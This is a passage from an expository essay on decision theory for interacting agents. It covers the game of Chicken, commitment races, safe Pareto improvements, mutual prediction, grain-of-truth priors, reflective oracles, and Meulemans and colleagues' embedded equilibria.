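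One reader of Demski's post proposed a proof-based program for Chicken that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. It would swerve against a copy of itself and against an opponent who always dares. Another reader asked what a person should do against a version of this program with far more computing power. The person can dare, because the program will simulate them, find that they dare, and swerve. The program's extra computing power is a disadvantage, as it is for the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor. The first reader answered that the person wins by assuming that the program's proof system is consistent, which the program itself can't prove.

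### Waiting, and making a crash less costly

Demski points out that choosing a policy sooner is never worse if one of the policies is to wait and think. Two drivers who both wait can learn about each other before they choose. But a driver who is known to wait and then give the best response gives the other driver a reason to commit first, and will then get −1.

The waiting driver could protect itself by resolving to dare against anyone who committed to daring because they expected it to swerve. Opponents who foresee this gain nothing by committing. The driver could still swerve for a madman who would have dared anyway. This policy depends on telling why an opponent dares. Whenever the driver mistakes a madman for someone who was counting on it to swerve, it loses 10 instead of 1. The open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues face a similar choice between being exploitable and sometimes crashing.

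Another approach is to limit the damage if commitments clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents play a game that never leaves any of them worse off, however they would otherwise have played, and sometimes leaves them better off. For example, two drivers could agree that whenever both would have dared, they will stop and pay a fine of 2 each instead of crashing. Each then saves 8, and in all other cases nothing changes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, posted a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

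The agreement is safe only if the drivers keep choosing as though a crash still meant a loss of 10. If they take the smaller loss into account, daring becomes better than swerving once q is above 1/3 instead of 9/11, so a driver with q = 1/2 would start daring. The drivers therefore need to commit to how they choose as well as to the fine, before their other commitments make this impossible.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can easily resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it has committed itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The revised post claims only that, if both sides race, the proposal could stop a slight incompatibility between their commitments from escalating into a disaster.

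### The regress of mutual prediction

Agents that don't want to bully each other still have to predict someone who is predicting them. Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly, care only about the current round, and update on what they see. Each starts out 95% confident that the other always swerves and 5% confident that the other always dares. In the first round, daring has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and swerving has one of −0.05, so both dare and crash. Each is now certain that the other always dares, so both swerve in the second round. Each driver has then seen the other dare once and swerve once. Both drivers' priors gave this sequence a probability of zero, so neither can update on it.

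Adding the missing policy, "dare once, then always swerve", to both priors can change what the drivers do, so that the larger priors don't contain their actual policies either. Suppose each driver now assigns 91% probability to always swerving, 5% to always daring and 4% to the new policy. Both still dare in the first round and swerve in the second. Each is then certain that the other will keep swerving, so both dare in the third round, and again each sees the other do something it had ruled out.

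*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes in general terms the loop that arises when agents predict each other. Each agent's best response depends on its hypotheses about the other. If the second agent adds the first agent's best response to its hypotheses, its own best response may change, and the first agent then has to add that new response to its hypotheses. The loop ends only when the set of hypotheses already includes the agents that reason with it.

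A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the true hypothesis about the world, including the other agents. Even if that probability is only 1/1,024, the agent's expected total prediction error over all future rounds is at most ten bits. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that behaviour in a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if every player has a grain of truth, knows their own payoffs and sees every action.

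This result is powerful because it doesn't require the players to start with the same beliefs. But the condition is hard to meet if the players consider many possible opponents. A player needs a broad set of hypotheses to learn about unfamiliar opponents, but its best response to that set may be a policy that the opponent's hypotheses don't cover. Meulemans and colleagues cite work on this difficulty going back to a 1997 paper by the economist John Nachbar.

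### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to construct hypotheses that contain the agents who use them. They imagined that every program can consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?" That program may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

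The oracle avoids contradiction by sometimes answering randomly. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can instead answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

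Two drivers in Chicken could each ask a reflective oracle whether the other's probability of daring is above 1/10, and swerve if it is. The oracle can answer consistently in three ways, which correspond to the game's three equilibria: the first driver dares and the second swerves, the reverse, or each dares with probability 1/10. A reflective oracle therefore lets the drivers predict each other. But different oracles give different predictions, so the drivers need to consult the same one, and that oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

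Jan Leike and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to give very general learners a grain of truth. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans as well as possible under these beliefs. But AIXI isn't computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. If the hypotheses also include programs with a reflective oracle, they cover worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, though no real computer can run such agents.

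### Agents that include themselves in their prior

AIXI still treats itself as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents with a prior over "universes". Each universe assigns probabilities to everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, so the prior also includes a distribution over the agent's policies. Like other evidential agents, such an agent treats an action it is considering as evidence, here about which universe it is in. If the prior makes the agent's policy independent of the rest of the universe, its actions give no evidence about the rest, and it makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian planner. Its choices differ when the prior favours universes that contain similar agents.

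The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The two players are identical agents who care only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical, but each assigns a prior probability α to the other having exactly the same policy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is drawn independently from a broad range.

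Let β be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and c the chance that an unrelated opponent would cooperate now. Cooperating is worth 2β + 2(1 − β)c, and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − β)c. The agent therefore cooperates once β is above one half, whatever c is.

Every round in which the two make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α is 20%. Suppose also that 10% of the range consists of policies that always defect against a defector, and that the rest of the range is cut in half with each further round of mutual defection. The agents then behave as follows:

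| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that a randomly drawn policy would have defected every time | Probability of facing a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if α were below 1/11, they would defect forever, because the hypothesis that they are two unrelated agents who always defect would remain too likely.

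So cooperation depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α by appealing to simplicity, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. A particular pair of copies is therefore simpler than a particular pair of different agents. But α is the total weight of all the universes with copies, and two agents can differ in far more ways than they can be the same. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any such simplicity-based prior links some policies strongly to some environments, but we can't infer the size of α from this.

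An agent with no beliefs about its own policy can also come to cooperate. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, such an agent gives probability α to an environment that copies its move, and it starts to cooperate under the same condition on α. It wrongly believes its choice causes the other agent to cooperate. They think this belief is harder to justify than a belief in identical agents, though both lead to the same behaviour.

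### Embedded equilibria

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and these beliefs correctly predict what happens. Two agents can be in such an equilibrium when they both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will do whatever it does, and since both cooperate, nothing they observe contradicts this belief. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium each player treats the other's choice as fixed. In Chicken, the same beliefs make it stable for both drivers to swerve.

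These beliefs include a claim about what would happen if the agent did something it never does. In a plain *embedded equilibrium*, this claim comes from an agreed description, external to the agents, of how their policies depend on each other. For instance, if a designer requires all the agents to run the same code, none of them can change without the others. If the policies are instead described as independent, an embedded equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. Whoever describes the situation therefore decides which policies vary together, as in the disputes over Newcomb's problem.

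Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a repeated game, agents of this kind come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The result requires each agent to have a grain of truth, know its own payoffs, see all the actions, and have a prior that gives every possible history and action a positive probability. To get close to an embedded equilibrium that isn't merely subjective, the agents must also have the same prior over universes. Demski saw no reason to expect separate agents to have such a common prior.

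Outside repeated games of this kind, agents may also have to learn their payoffs, and the result is then much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Two drivers could crash in every round because each believes that swerving would be no better, and neither would ever learn that this is false. The agent in the five-and-ten problem avoids the $10 for a similar reason. Exploration might correct such beliefs, but it can also do serious harm, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how to explore safely.

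The paper uses reflective oracles to show that agents can have a grain of truth about universes that contain them. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include agents that use the same predictor. As with the oracle, all the agents must share the inductor, and the paper acknowledges that this amounts to "precomputed consistency". The inductor is also impossible to compute, and according to the paper, any practical approximation would probably lack a grain of truth. The paper cites parallel work by Cole Wyeth and Hutter on a similar agent that isn't among its own hypotheses and fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

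### Whether these agents select policies

These agents select actions. Formally, each computes a policy, but that policy must be the best one after every history, given the beliefs the agent would have at that point. The agents update on their observations and their own actions. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, they maximise action-evidential value. Meulemans and colleagues set aside policy-evidential theory and FDT because both are hard to formalise in their setting and have little in common with current AI models, which predict what comes next from what came before.

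They say that their theory captures some of the core intuitions behind FDT without needing logical counterfactuals. This is fair for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. But an agent that updates in this way would still refuse to pay after seeing tails in counterfactual mugging, and it would pay in XOR blackmail, like the evidential agents discussed earlier.

In Chicken, this difference can help agents that choose actions. The driver at the beginning, who gave 90% to opponents who respond to its policy and 10% to copies, valued daring at −0.1 and swerving at −0.9. A driver who chooses actions might also give 10% to facing a copy, but expect the other 90% to swerve whatever it does. Daring is still worth −0.1, but swerving is now worth 0, so this driver swerves, and two such drivers don't crash. However, an opponent who can commit to daring will get 1 every time, because this driver updates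 on the commitment and swerves.
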